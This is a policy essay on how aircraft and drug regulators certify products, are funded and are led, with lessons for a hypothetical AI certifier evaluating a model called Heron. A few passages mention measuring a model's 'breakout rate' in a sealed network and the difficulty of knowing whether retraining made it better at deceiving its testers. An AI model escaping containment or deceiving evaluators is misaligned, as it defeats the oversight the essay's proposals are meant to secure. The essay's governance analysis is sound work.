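Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager in Renton, Washington, signed the Boeing 787's battery conditions "pursuant to the authority delegated to me by the Administrator", who heads the agency. That authority came from Congress in two steps. Section 44702 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Administrator, rather than the President or the Secretary of Transportation, the power to issue certificates. Section 106 of the same title lets the Administrator delegate powers to FAA employees, who may delegate them further.

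The Administrator reports to the Secretary on most matters. Certification is an exception, as section 106 of the U.S. Code makes clear.

| Decision | Can the Secretary stop it? |
|---|---|
| Granting or refusing a certificate | No. The Administrator's decision is "administratively final" |
| Moving the FAA's safety powers elsewhere in the department | Not without a law or a formal reorganization plan |
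| An ordinary safety rule | No. The Secretary may not even require the FAA to submit it for approval |
| A rule that is significant or likely to cost $250 million or more in a year | Yes, by returning it within 30 days. Silence counts as approval |
| An emergency rule of the same importance | Yes, by objecting in writing within five working days |

Congress thus let the Transportation Secretary influence general policy but not decide whether a particular aircraft passes. A rule that raises costs for every airline involves a choice between safety and money, for which voters can reasonably hold a cabinet member responsible. Deciding whether the 787's wing is strong enough involves no such choice. The same division would let a Commerce Secretary approve the maximum breakout rate for all frontier models but not overrule a finding that Heron had exceeded it.

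Section 106 also forbids the Secretary and the Administrator to submit their decisions for approval to a committee or organization created by executive order. CAISI has no similar protection. Legal finality does not fully shield the Administrator from presidential influence, however. President Trump announced the grounding of the 737 MAX in March 2019, shortly before the FAA issued its order, and an Administrator who resists a President may not stay in office for long.

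A company that disagrees with a finding during certification can appeal to more senior FAA staff, then to the Associate Administrator for Aviation Safety, who must give written reasons, and finally to the Administrator. The courts cannot review these decisions. FAA employees working on the project can also appeal, for example if an engineer thinks a manager has accepted weak evidence. Officials must disclose any private contact with the company about the appeal. Passengers and pilots' unions cannot appeal, but they can comment on proposed special conditions.

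The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more separate from the politicians above it than the FAA is. It is a legal person and issues type certificates in its own name. The EU's AI Office has no comparable independence. The European Commission adopts the binding aviation rules, and national authorities generally issue the certificates for individual aircraft. In other respects EASA works much like the FAA, and its *Aircraft certification* gives the same five-year period for large aircraft.

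A company can appeal an EASA decision against it to a board whose members take no instructions and may not hold other jobs in the agency, and then to the EU's courts. Anyone other than the applicant can appeal only if the decision concerns them directly and individually, which few passengers could show. Compared with the FAA's process, the board gives a company a fresh review, but it needs experts who are independent of both the agency and the industry. Aviation has enough retired engineers to supply them. The United States has so few frontier laboratories that an AI certifier might struggle to find three people who understand the tests and have never worked for one of the companies or the certifier.

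### Accepting another country's certificate

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognize each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets these standards but does not certify aircraft. A 787 registered in the United States can therefore land in Tokyo without Japan inspecting its design.

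A country importing a new aircraft type usually issues its own type certificate, relying on a bilateral agreement to avoid repeating the home authority's work. Under American regulations, the FAA may certify a foreign design if the authority in its home country has examined and tested it and certifies that it meets American requirements or equivalent ones. EASA, the FAA and Transport Canada validate each other's certifications in this way. Each agency keeps the right to ask questions and to refuse, which it would lose if foreign certificates took effect automatically.

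To check whether such trust is warranted, ICAO audits countries' oversight of their airlines, airports and aircraft. The FAA also makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short of ICAO's standards.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, usually countries, and leave companies and models to national regulators. To be certified, a country would have to adopt agreed minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. Because Aldgate would deal only with its own regulator, its government would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors might steal Heron's secrets. Countries with little expertise could ask the Organization to monitor companies for them.

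Countries that stayed out would lose trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialized chips. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the bans a condition of certification, so a government that exempted a friendly neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

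The proposal assumes that the leading AI countries already have national regulators. The United States has no certifier, so it would either fail the assessment or insist on standards low enough to pass. Excluding it would also be more painful than barring a small country's airlines, which the FAA can do with little harm to Americans. A country that refused every product made with American AI would hurt its own companies first.

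The import ban would also be hard to enforce at borders, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a foreign model helped to design a car the way an airport official can read an aircraft's registration. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. The ban would probably work best on access to the models themselves, which a regulator can trace to a few large sellers, and worst on everything made with their help.

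### What an AI certifier could copy

An AI certifier could easily adopt the certification basis. It could tell Aldgate on the day it applies which tests Heron must pass and what counts as passing, then keep to that list unless a new danger appears. Five years would be too long for the guarantee, because developers replace their leading models within months, and a list of tests from 2021 would have contained little about models that break into computer networks. A guarantee of perhaps six months would give Aldgate some certainty without fixing the tests for long.

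Each of the three certificates has a rough counterpart for AI models. A type certificate for Heron would cover its weights, safeguards and permitted tools as one package. A production certificate would matter less, because a computer can copy weights exactly. An airworthiness certificate would confirm that the copy of Heron on Aldgate's servers matches the version the certifier tested, with the same safeguards switched on.

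The 24-hour reports and directives could also apply to AI models, at least those that stay on their developers' servers. A directive could require Aldgate to repair a safeguard by Friday or switch off one tool, whereas the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two whole models.

A provisional type certificate lets an aircraft fly under restrictions before it is fully certified. It lasts 12 or 24 months, depending on the class. For the 12-month class, the manufacturer must already hold a certificate for another aircraft in the same category, and a prototype must have flown at least 100 hours. An AI certifier could likewise let Aldgate offer Heron to a few hospitals for three months, if Aldgate had a good record with an earlier model.

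Special conditions would be hard to copy for AI models. The FAA could write nine requirements for the 787's batteries because it already had rules for most of the aircraft, and because engineers had learned from decades of battery fires which hazards to guard against. The requirements had to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. Federal law has provided for aircraft certification since 1926, and much of the rulebook is a response to accidents. For Heron, almost every requirement would be a special condition, and there would be no established level of safety to match.

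The rules on modifications raise a similar problem. The FAA calls a change "minor" if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else affecting airworthiness. An engineer can usually tell that a new seat cover qualifies, but nobody can yet tell by inspecting Heron's weights whether another week of training has made it better at deceiving its testers. Until someone can, the certifier would have to treat most retraining as a major change and repeat at least some of the tests, which would be expensive if Aldgate updates Heron every month.

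Airlines can also earn permissions through experience. Twin-engined airliners may fly routes far from any airport, but manufacturers have to track how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. The target is at most two shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours for routes up to three hours from an airport, and at most one for routes farther from one. An AI certifier might want to widen Heron's permissions in the same way as safe use accumulates. But while past flights over the Atlantic are fairly good evidence about the next one, a million hours of letter-writing reveal little about how Heron would behave with access to a power company's network. Attackers also study a model's weaknesses, so its failures are harder to predict from past use than those caused by weather or metal fatigue. Each new model also starts with no record.

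Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett suggest in *AI Certification* (2021) that certifiers can cope with such change by emphasizing requirements for how a developer governs itself, which stay useful, and adjusting the technical requirements as the technology changes. For example, a rule that a named person at Aldgate can halt a training run would stay useful longer than any particular test of hacking skill. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the certifier would need enough staff to keep rewriting the technical requirements. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 people, and the products it certifies change far more slowly than AI models.

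## How do medicines agencies approve a drug, and how do fees and deadlines affect them?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines on the evidence of trials in patients, because nobody can calculate from a molecule's structure whether it will help people with Alzheimer's disease. Examiners also learn what a frontier model does mainly by trying it. In this respect a model is more like a drug than an aircraft, because engineers can calculate a good deal about a wing before it flies.

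One of the FDA's most disputed decisions concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. The drug went through nearly every stage of the approval process, and some stages went badly.

### From the first patient to the market

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA the results of its animal tests, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin once an ethics board approves it. But the company may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

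Phase 1 trials test for a safe dose, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands to test whether the drug works. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that human trials typically last five to ten years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved.

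Biogen's early trial of aducanumab enrolled 165 patients, about 40 of whom received a placebo. Scans showed that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The company then skipped phase 2 and began two phase 3 trials with about 1,640 patients each. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

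American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could conclude that it has the claimed effect. A well-controlled trial compares the drug with something else, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, and normally assigns patients to the groups at random. The FDA long read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two successful trials, although a 1997 law lets it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The FDA prefers two because a useless drug is much less likely to succeed twice by luck. By the usual convention, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials.

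The drug must also be safe enough for its purpose, so reviewers accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill. About a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

An application can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. A team of doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then examines it, and inspectors may visit the factories and trial sites. The statisticians get data on individual patients and can redo the company's calculations. For aducanumab, the clinical reviewer favoured approval, but the statistical reviewer found that the evidence was insufficient.

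In difficult cases the FDA consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the reviewers in public and then hold a non-binding vote. In November 2020, the committee considered whether the one positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA still approved the drug on 7 June 2021, and three members resigned in protest. Ramachandran (2022) told a House committee that the episode had exposed longstanding problems at the agency.

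A medicines agency can legally ignore a committee's advice, and is sometimes right to, since the members spend a day or two on a file that the staff have studied for months. But a public vote makes it harder for the agency to ignore the committee quietly. Public votes would be useful for an AI certifier, provided it could find enough experts with no ties to the developers.

After approval, the company must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can change the label, restrict the drug or withdraw it. A 2007 law strengthened safety monitoring and let the FDA require new studies of drugs already on sale, though *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* describes the law's effect on how often and how soon the agency acts as poorly understood. These powers matter because trials miss many safety problems. About a third of new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010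 later needed significant safety action, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Finding such a danger may also expose a mistake in the original review, which gives an agency a reason not to search thoroughly.

### Approval on a substitute measure

After the committee met, the FDA changed the basis for approving aducanumab to accelerated approval, a procedure from 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for new drugs. A company can qualify by showing an effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do better.

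The surrogate for aducanumab was the removal of amyloid. Critics objected that earlier drugs had removed amyloid without helping patients. Two later drugs of the same type did slow decline modestly in large trials, so the surrogate may have been better than the critics thought. Nobody will learn whether it correctly predicted a benefit from aducanumab, because Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early.

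Withdrawing a drug can take years if the company resists. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, and the agency proposed withdrawal the next year, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must report progress every 180 days, and they break the law if they don't pursue the trial diligently. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, although the company can still present its case and appeal to the Commissioner, who heads the agency.

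Heron's breakout rate is also a surrogate, because a certifier would measure it in a sealed test network to predict what Heron will do in real ones. If the certifier relied on this measure, it could copy the 2022 law and require Aldgate to begin monitoring Heron in actual use before approval, while Aldgate still has something to gain by cooperating.

### Who can overrule the reviewers?

The US Congress gave the power to approve drugs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the President's cabinet. The Secretary delegates it to the Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who delegates it to the directors of the FDA's centres for drugs and for biological products such as vaccines. The directors let senior staff sign many decisions. The Secretary can take back delegated powers, and in 2020 Alex Azar, then Secretary, reserved the signing of new FDA rules for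 himself. But the Transportation Secretary cannot take over the power to certify aircraft, because Congress gave it directly to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration.

In December 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg to refuse an application to sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without prescription to girls under 17. The FDA's drug centre had concluded that these girls could use it safely, and Hamburg agreed. Sebelius said that some girls can become pregnant at 11 and that the manufacturer had not shown that the youngest would understand the instructions. Hamburg complied but published a statement saying that she disagreed.

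In April 2013 a federal judge ordered the FDA to lift the age limit, calling the Secretary's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The administration soon dropped its appeal. The courts took 16 months to correct the decision, and they could do so partly because Hamburg had put the scientific conclusion on record, without which the public would have seen an ordinary refusal.

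Senior scientists at the FDA overruled the agency's own statisticians on aducanumab. An agency needs to be able to overrule its reviewers, because they can be wrong and someone has to settle disagreements. The procedure was weak because FDA staff had prepared a joint briefing document with Biogen, so the advisory committee received the agency's case and the company's in one text. No cabinet member intervened, so shielding an AI certifier from the Commerce Secretary would not prevent this kind of closeness between regulator and company.

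More recent disputes have involved both kinds of pressure. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-ranking official, told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. The FDA approved the vaccine a month later with new restrictions. Brenner also helped oversee a programme that sped up approval of drugs the administration favoured. Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), an opinion article, accuses the administration of tying some approvals to political considerations. Marty Makary, who resigned as Commissioner in May 2026, says that tobacco companies used their connections to officials to press him to approve fruit-flavoured vapes, and that he refused.

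Senators can also use an appointment to influence a decision about one drug. In November 2026 the White House withdrew Heidi Overton, its nominee for Commissioner. *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA* (Lupkin, 2026) reports that senators opposed to abortion had wanted assurances about mail-order access to the abortion pill mifepristone before confirming her. Brenner is now acting Commissioner.

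Rapid turnover among the centre directors has affected companies more directly. At least ten people held the top posts at the two main review centres between January 2025 and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. One of them, Vinay Prasad, signed a letter in February 2026 refusing to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, and under him the FDA twice rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment. He left in April, and the agency approved both products in August. The first decisions may have been too strict, the later ones too lenient, or the companies may have improved their applications. But if approval seems to depend on who holds the post, a rejected company has a reason to wait for the next director instead of collecting better evidence.

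The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs, but the European Commission authorises them, because EU law limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to an agency. Each EU country appoints a member to the EMA's committee for human medicines, and experts from two national agencies usually lead the assessment. The committee has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission nearly always follows the opinion, and must explain in detail if it does not.

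The Commission can still ask the committee to reconsider its opinion. It did so in January 2025 for lecanemab, a later amyloid drug, because new safety information had appeared. The committee kept its favourable opinion, and the Commission authorised the drug in April. The committee had recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021, six months after the American approval, and Biogen withdrew its application.

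Under the European arrangement, Sebelius could still have refused Plan B, but she would have had to contradict a published scientific opinion. An American certifier could get much the same benefit by publishing its staff's finding on Heron before the official with the final say decides.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the 1980s companies and patients complained that the FDA was too slow, and Congress did not want to pay for enough reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review times. The agency now aims to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods start after an initial 60-day check.

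The FDA can meet its deadline for reviewing a drug by either approving or rejecting it. If it misses the deadline, the review continues, whereas under OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, the developer could then release its model. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* states that the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications from the 2024 financial year and was meeting eight of ten for 2025. It had approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones from 2024 in the first round of review.

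Fees now pay for most of the FDA's drug review. The *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from Congress on this work, so fees supplied 77%. Together they paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. A full application cost $4.31 million that year, according to HBW Insight's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase*. But application fees are meant to raise only a fifth of the fee revenue. The rest comes from annual fees on products already approved, and the FDA pools all of it, so a reviewer's salary does not depend on whether she approves a particular drug.

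Congress also tried to stop itself from using the fees as an excuse to cut its own contribution. The FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps paying at least what the agency spent on drug review in 1997, adjusted for inflation. This minimum was $288 million in 2025. The safeguard could backfire, because if Congress cut its funding below the minimum, the FDA would lose the fees as well.

Congress must renew the law every five years. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, defends this cycle as long enough to plan hiring and short enough to adjust the goals. The current version expires on 30 September 2027, and BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, notes that the FDA will lose its authority to collect fees if Congress does not renew the law in time. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates a letter of commitments with the industry. RAPS, a professional society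 for regulatory staff, quotes Makary telling companies at the first meeting of the current round, "we want your input on how to make it better." The FDA also consults patients, doctors and consumer groups, which do not pay the fees.

BIO credits the fees with largely ending the delay between foreign and American approvals. The FDA says it became faster without lowering its standards, but researchers have argued for almost 20 years about whether those standards fell.

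### Do reviewers rush to meet deadlines?

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found more safety problems in drugs approved in the two months before a deadline than in drugs approved at other times. The FDA replied that their data contained errors. Carpenter conceded that they had missed four or five severe warnings, known as black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many itself. He then published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others.

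These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 were errors, the rate near deadlines would fall to about 10%. That is still higher than the rate in the second group, but a dispute over a few labels would noticeably narrow the gap.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with 337 drugs. The table shows odds ratios from both studies. A ratio of 3 means the odds of the problem were three times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline.

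| Later problem | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, original 2008 figures | Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The evidence that deadlines change the timing of approvals is stronger. For priority drugs, the monthly chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in their approvals moved too.

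The effect of deadlines on safety is harder to establish, because a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and also cause more problems later, without the deadline causing either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli make a related objection to the 2012 study. They say that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors, and that with corrected data the link is neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had already taken a side by helping to write the FDA's reply in 2008, and Carpenter had taken a side too.

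Cohen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by looking at the time of year when drugs were approved instead of at the legal deadlines. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would come in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% in a sample from Europe and Asia. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asian countries. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths, although they did not appear more novel or harder to review. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

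That estimate depends on side-effect reports, which are incomplete and more numerous for popular drugs. It also leaves out the benefit to patients who got a drug sooner. Regulators may well be too cautious in general, in which case some haste could do more good than harm, but there is no good reason to relax the standard only in December. Deadlines clearly lead officials to bunch their approvals and probably make some reviews worse, but nobody has a reliable figure for the harm.

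### Reviewers who leave for industry

Companies also hire people who have reviewed their drugs. A 2016 study by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who later directed an FDA centre, traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. In 2018 the journal *Science* looked at 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 approvals and then left the agency. Eleven of them were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

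Neither count shows that anyone approved a bad drug in the hope of a job. The samples are small, and doctors who can judge cancer trials have few other places to work. An ambitious reviewer might even be strict, since companies pay for people who can find the flaws in an application before the FDA does. But federal law still leaves room for suspicion. It permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government on a specific case they handled, but generally lets them advise the same company behind the scenes.

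The temptation would be greater at an AI certifier. A drug reviewer who annoys one company can apply to hundreds of others, whereas someone who examines Heron has perhaps five potential employers for the same skills, all regulated by her office and able to pay far more than the government. A long ban on joining them would give people less reason to suspect examiners of favouring a future employer, but it would also put off many of the best applicants unless the certifier paid them for the months when they could not take such a job.

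### An AI certifier with five customers

Fees could easily fund the certifier. If five developers each submitted three models a year and paid the FDA's fee of $4.31 million per application, it would collect about $65 million, more than four times CAISI's current funding.

The certifier's dependence on individual developers would be the greater problem. One application fee is about 0.3% of the FDA's yearly target for fee income, so the agency can reject a drug without worrying about its budget. If five AI developers paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the certifier's fee income. A developer such as Aldgate could threaten that income by merging with a rival or giving up frontier training.

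Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the total in law and dividing it among the remaining developers. Aldgate's departure would then raise its rivals' bills by a quarter and leave the certifier's income unchanged. An annual levy would also be better than a charge per model, because a charge per model would give the certifier a reason to encourage applications. The FDA aims to keep a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending. A certifier with five payers would need more, perhaps a year's worth, because one company contesting its bill in court could withhold a fifth of the money.

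The five-year fee negotiation is the part of the FDA's arrangement least worth copying. Drug companies differ in size and interests, and patients' groups are numerous and well organised. Five AI developers could easily agree on their demands, with no comparable groups to oppose them. If the certifier's funding expired every five years, the developers could offer to support its renewal in return for shorter tests. They would have less bargaining power if the levy were permanent and Congress set the deadlines in a separate law.

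Deadlines would also put more pressure on staff in each decision than they do at the FDA, which can be late with a few drugs and still reach its 90% goal. With 15 models a year, two late decisions would lower the certifier's on-time rate to 87%. A sensible rule would stop the clock whenever Aldgate retrains Heron or submits important new results. The FDA does something similar. It extended the aducanumab review by three months after Biogen sent more data, then approved the drug on the last permitted day.

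Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators do a second review of some of the drugs they approve in busy periods, before giving final permission. This would suit AI models that stay on their developers' servers. The certifier could let Aldgate release Heron to a limited group on the day of the deadline, have a second team repeat the most important tests over the next month, and widen access only if that team confirmed the results.

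## How are the heads of safety regulators appointed, and what do fixed terms achieve?

The head of the FAA has a five-year term and the head of the FDA has no fixed term, but the President can dismiss either at any time. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, have fixed terms and protection against removal. In the EU, boards that include representatives of its member countries choose the heads of safety agencies. In Britain, a civil servant runs the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

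| Body | In charge | Who appoints and confirms | Required qualifications | Term and renewal | Grounds for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | One Administrator | President, with Senate consent | US citizen with management and aviation experience; no active military officers, or officers retired for under seven years | Five years; no bar on renewal | None listed |
| FDA | One Commissioner | President, with Senate consent | None | No term | None listed |
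| NRC | Five commissioners | President, with Senate consent; at most three from one party | US citizen | Five years, staggered; no bar on renewal | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| EASA | One Executive Director | Management board, from the European Commission's list | Merit and documented aviation experience | Five years; one extension of up to five | None listed, but needs a Commission proposal and two-thirds of the board |
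| EMA | One Executive Director | Management board, on the Commission's proposal, after a hearing in the European Parliament | None specific | Five years; renewable once | None listed, but needs a Commission proposal |
| MHRA (UK) | One chief executive | Civil service competition; no vote in Parliament | Set in the job advertisement | None in statute | Ordinary civil service rules |

The American rows follow the U.S. Code, using Title 42 for the NRC, Title 21 for the FDA and the transportation title for the FAA. The EASA and EMA rows follow EU regulations of 2018 and 2004. No statute creates the post of MHRA chief executive in Britain. The MHRA is part of the health department, and its chief executive exercises powers that legally belong to ministers.

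Congress has waived its own requirements when a President wanted someone who did not meet them. The law long barred military officers from running the FAA, but Congress exempted General William McKee in 1965 and Admiral James Busey in 1989, according to the FAA's history of its Administrators. Alexander Butterfield, who could not get an exemption in 1973, resigned his Air Force commission instead.

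An AI certifier could ask for experience in the field too, but most people who have it got it at a company the certifier would regulate. The FAA's leaders cannot own shares in aviation companies, except through an index fund. An engineer with five years at Aldgate probably holds shares she cannot easily sell, because Aldgate is private. A statute that copied the FAA's rule would need to give her a way to dispose of them, or it would exclude many of the best candidates.

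Under the European procedure, the Commission controls the list of candidates, and national governments, through the board, pick from it. Neither can install a favourite alone, but the procedure has more steps that can go wrong. In 2014 an EU court annulled the appointment of Guido Rasi, the director of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), three years after he started, because of a flaw in how the Commission had drawn up its shortlist. He stepped aside, and the board appointed him again a year later.

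### How long do they actually stay?

Congress gave the FAA Administrator a five-year term in 1994. When Jane Garvey became the first to serve under it, FlightGlobal noted that her predecessors had served at the President's pleasure, but legally she did too. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) explains that a fixed term alone "might inhibit, but not prevent" a dismissal.

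| Administrator | In office | Years served | Completed the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Garvey | August 1997 to August 2002 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Marion Blakey | September 2002 to September 2007 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Randolph Babbitt | June 2009 to December 2011 | 2.5 | No |
| Michael Huerta | January 2013 to January 2018 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Stephen Dickson | August 2019 to March 2022 | 2.6 | No |
| Michael Whitaker | October 2023 to January 2025 | 1.2 | No |
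| Bryan Bedford | Since July 2025 | | Due to end in 2030 |

Three of the six administrators who have left completed the five-year term. The FAA's list has Huerta leaving in January 2017, but the Flight Safety Foundation's *Dickson Sworn in To Head FAA* (2019) dates his resignation to January 2018, which would mean he served the full term. An FAA organization chart (2026) shows Bedford still in the post on 1 April 2026.

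The term seems to have had some effect. These six Administrators averaged 3.6 years, compared with 2.7 years for the 13 before them, none of whom served five. Garvey worked for 18 months under a President from the other party, and Huerta for a year. Before 1997, the longest such overlap was the ten weeks that John McLucas served under Jimmy Carter. But six people are too few to prove much, and the custom may already be weakening. Whitaker left on the day President Trump returned to office, with almost four years of his term remaining.

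The head of a regulator can achieve less without the government's support, even if they stay in office. Alexander Butterfield, the FAA Administrator, revealed in July 1973 that President Nixon secretly taped White House conversations. He kept his post until March 1975, but by the FAA's account many Republicans shunned him, and he clashed with the Transportation Secretary over who controlled aviation safety and found it hard to get much done.

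The FDA's Commissioner has no fixed term. Between November 1990 and May 2026, ten people held the post with Senate confirmation, one of them twice. Their 11 periods in office averaged 2.3 years, according to the dates in FDA's *Past Commissioners* and the agency's pages on Margaret Hamburg, Robert Califf, Scott Gottlieb, Stephen Hahn and Marty Makary. David Kessler and Hamburg each served about six years, while the other nine periods averaged only a year and a half. Gaffney (2015), in *Charts*, calculated that Hamburg would serve longer than her four predecessors combined.

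Both agencies have gone long periods without a confirmed head. From Garvey's arrival to April 2026, acting heads ran the FAA for about six and a half years, or 23% of the time. One of them, Daniel Elwell, had been in charge for 14 months when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FDA has lacked a confirmed Commissioner for more than ten of the 36 years since November 1990, or about 28% of the time. A fixed term makes the date of a vacancy predictable, but it does not require the President to nominate anyone or the Senate to vote.

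The FDA has had no confirmed commissioner since May 2026, when Makary resigned after less than 14 months. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the agency's food programme, became acting head two days later (FDA, *Acting Commissioners*). The White House did not nominate Heidi Overton until August (Hindustan Times, *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner, Robert F Kennedy Jr*), and it withdrew her name on 16 November. Diamantas then resigned with effect from 4 December (BioSpace, *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*), and Sara Brenner took over for the second time in two years.

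According to CBS News, the Senate is increasingly unlikely to confirm a Commissioner once Democrats take control in January. Brenner does not need their votes while she is acting head. Federal law usually lets an acting head serve for 210 days, and the count restarts when a first nomination fails. She could therefore stay until about the middle of June 2027, or longer if the President nominates someone else.

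Statutory limits on dismissal, which should make a term more secure, have not prevented recent dismissals from US federal boards and commissions. The Congressional Research Service counts 33 of these bodies with at least one full-time member whom the Senate confirms. Statutes limit the grounds for dismissal at 16 of them, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, four years before his term was due to end and without giving any of the statutory reasons. Members of at least eight of the 16 bodies have sued over similar dismissals, and the administration has argued in the Supreme Court that such protections are unconstitutional.

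### Five members with staggered terms

The terms of a commission's members end in different years, so a President who lets members serve them in full cannot replace everyone at once. This can limit one President's influence even if members have no protection from dismissal.

Suppose Congress creates an AI certifier modelled on the NRC. It has five members who serve five-year terms, and one term ends on 30 June each year. At most three members may belong to the same party. A President from Party B takes office on 20 January 2029 and inherits three members from Party A and two from Party B. The Senate confirms all the President's nominees on time.

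| Date | Seat that opens | Who fills it | Members from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | None | | 3 and 2 |
| July 2029 | Party B | Party B | 3 and 2 |
| July 2030 | Party A | Party B | 2 and 3 |
| July 2031 | Party A | Party A, because Party B is at its limit | 2 and 3 |
| July 2032 | Party B | Party B | 2 and 3 |

The President fills four of the five seats in four years, and the majority changes after about 17 months, though the timing depends on whose terms end first. If the order is random, there is a 60% chance that a Party A seat opens in the first July, which would give the President a majority after five months. There is a 30% chance that it takes until the second July and a 10% chance that it takes until the third.

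Without the party limit, the President could have given Party B four of the five seats by July 2032. The limit is weaker than it looks, because the President also chooses the members from Party A and can look for ones who agree with him.

If the Party A member whose term runs until June 2033 resigns in February 2029, the commission splits two against two. A tied vote fails, so the commission can't approve Heron if it is off the market or suspend it if it is already on sale. If the Senate confirms a replacement from Party B in September, the President gets a majority ten months earlier than he otherwise would have, and he will fill all five seats in one presidential term.

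Under the NRC's statute, a replacement serves only the rest of the departed member's term, which keeps the terms staggered. If each replacement got a full five-year term instead, two terms could end together, and after a few resignations a single President might be able to replace most of the commission within a few months.

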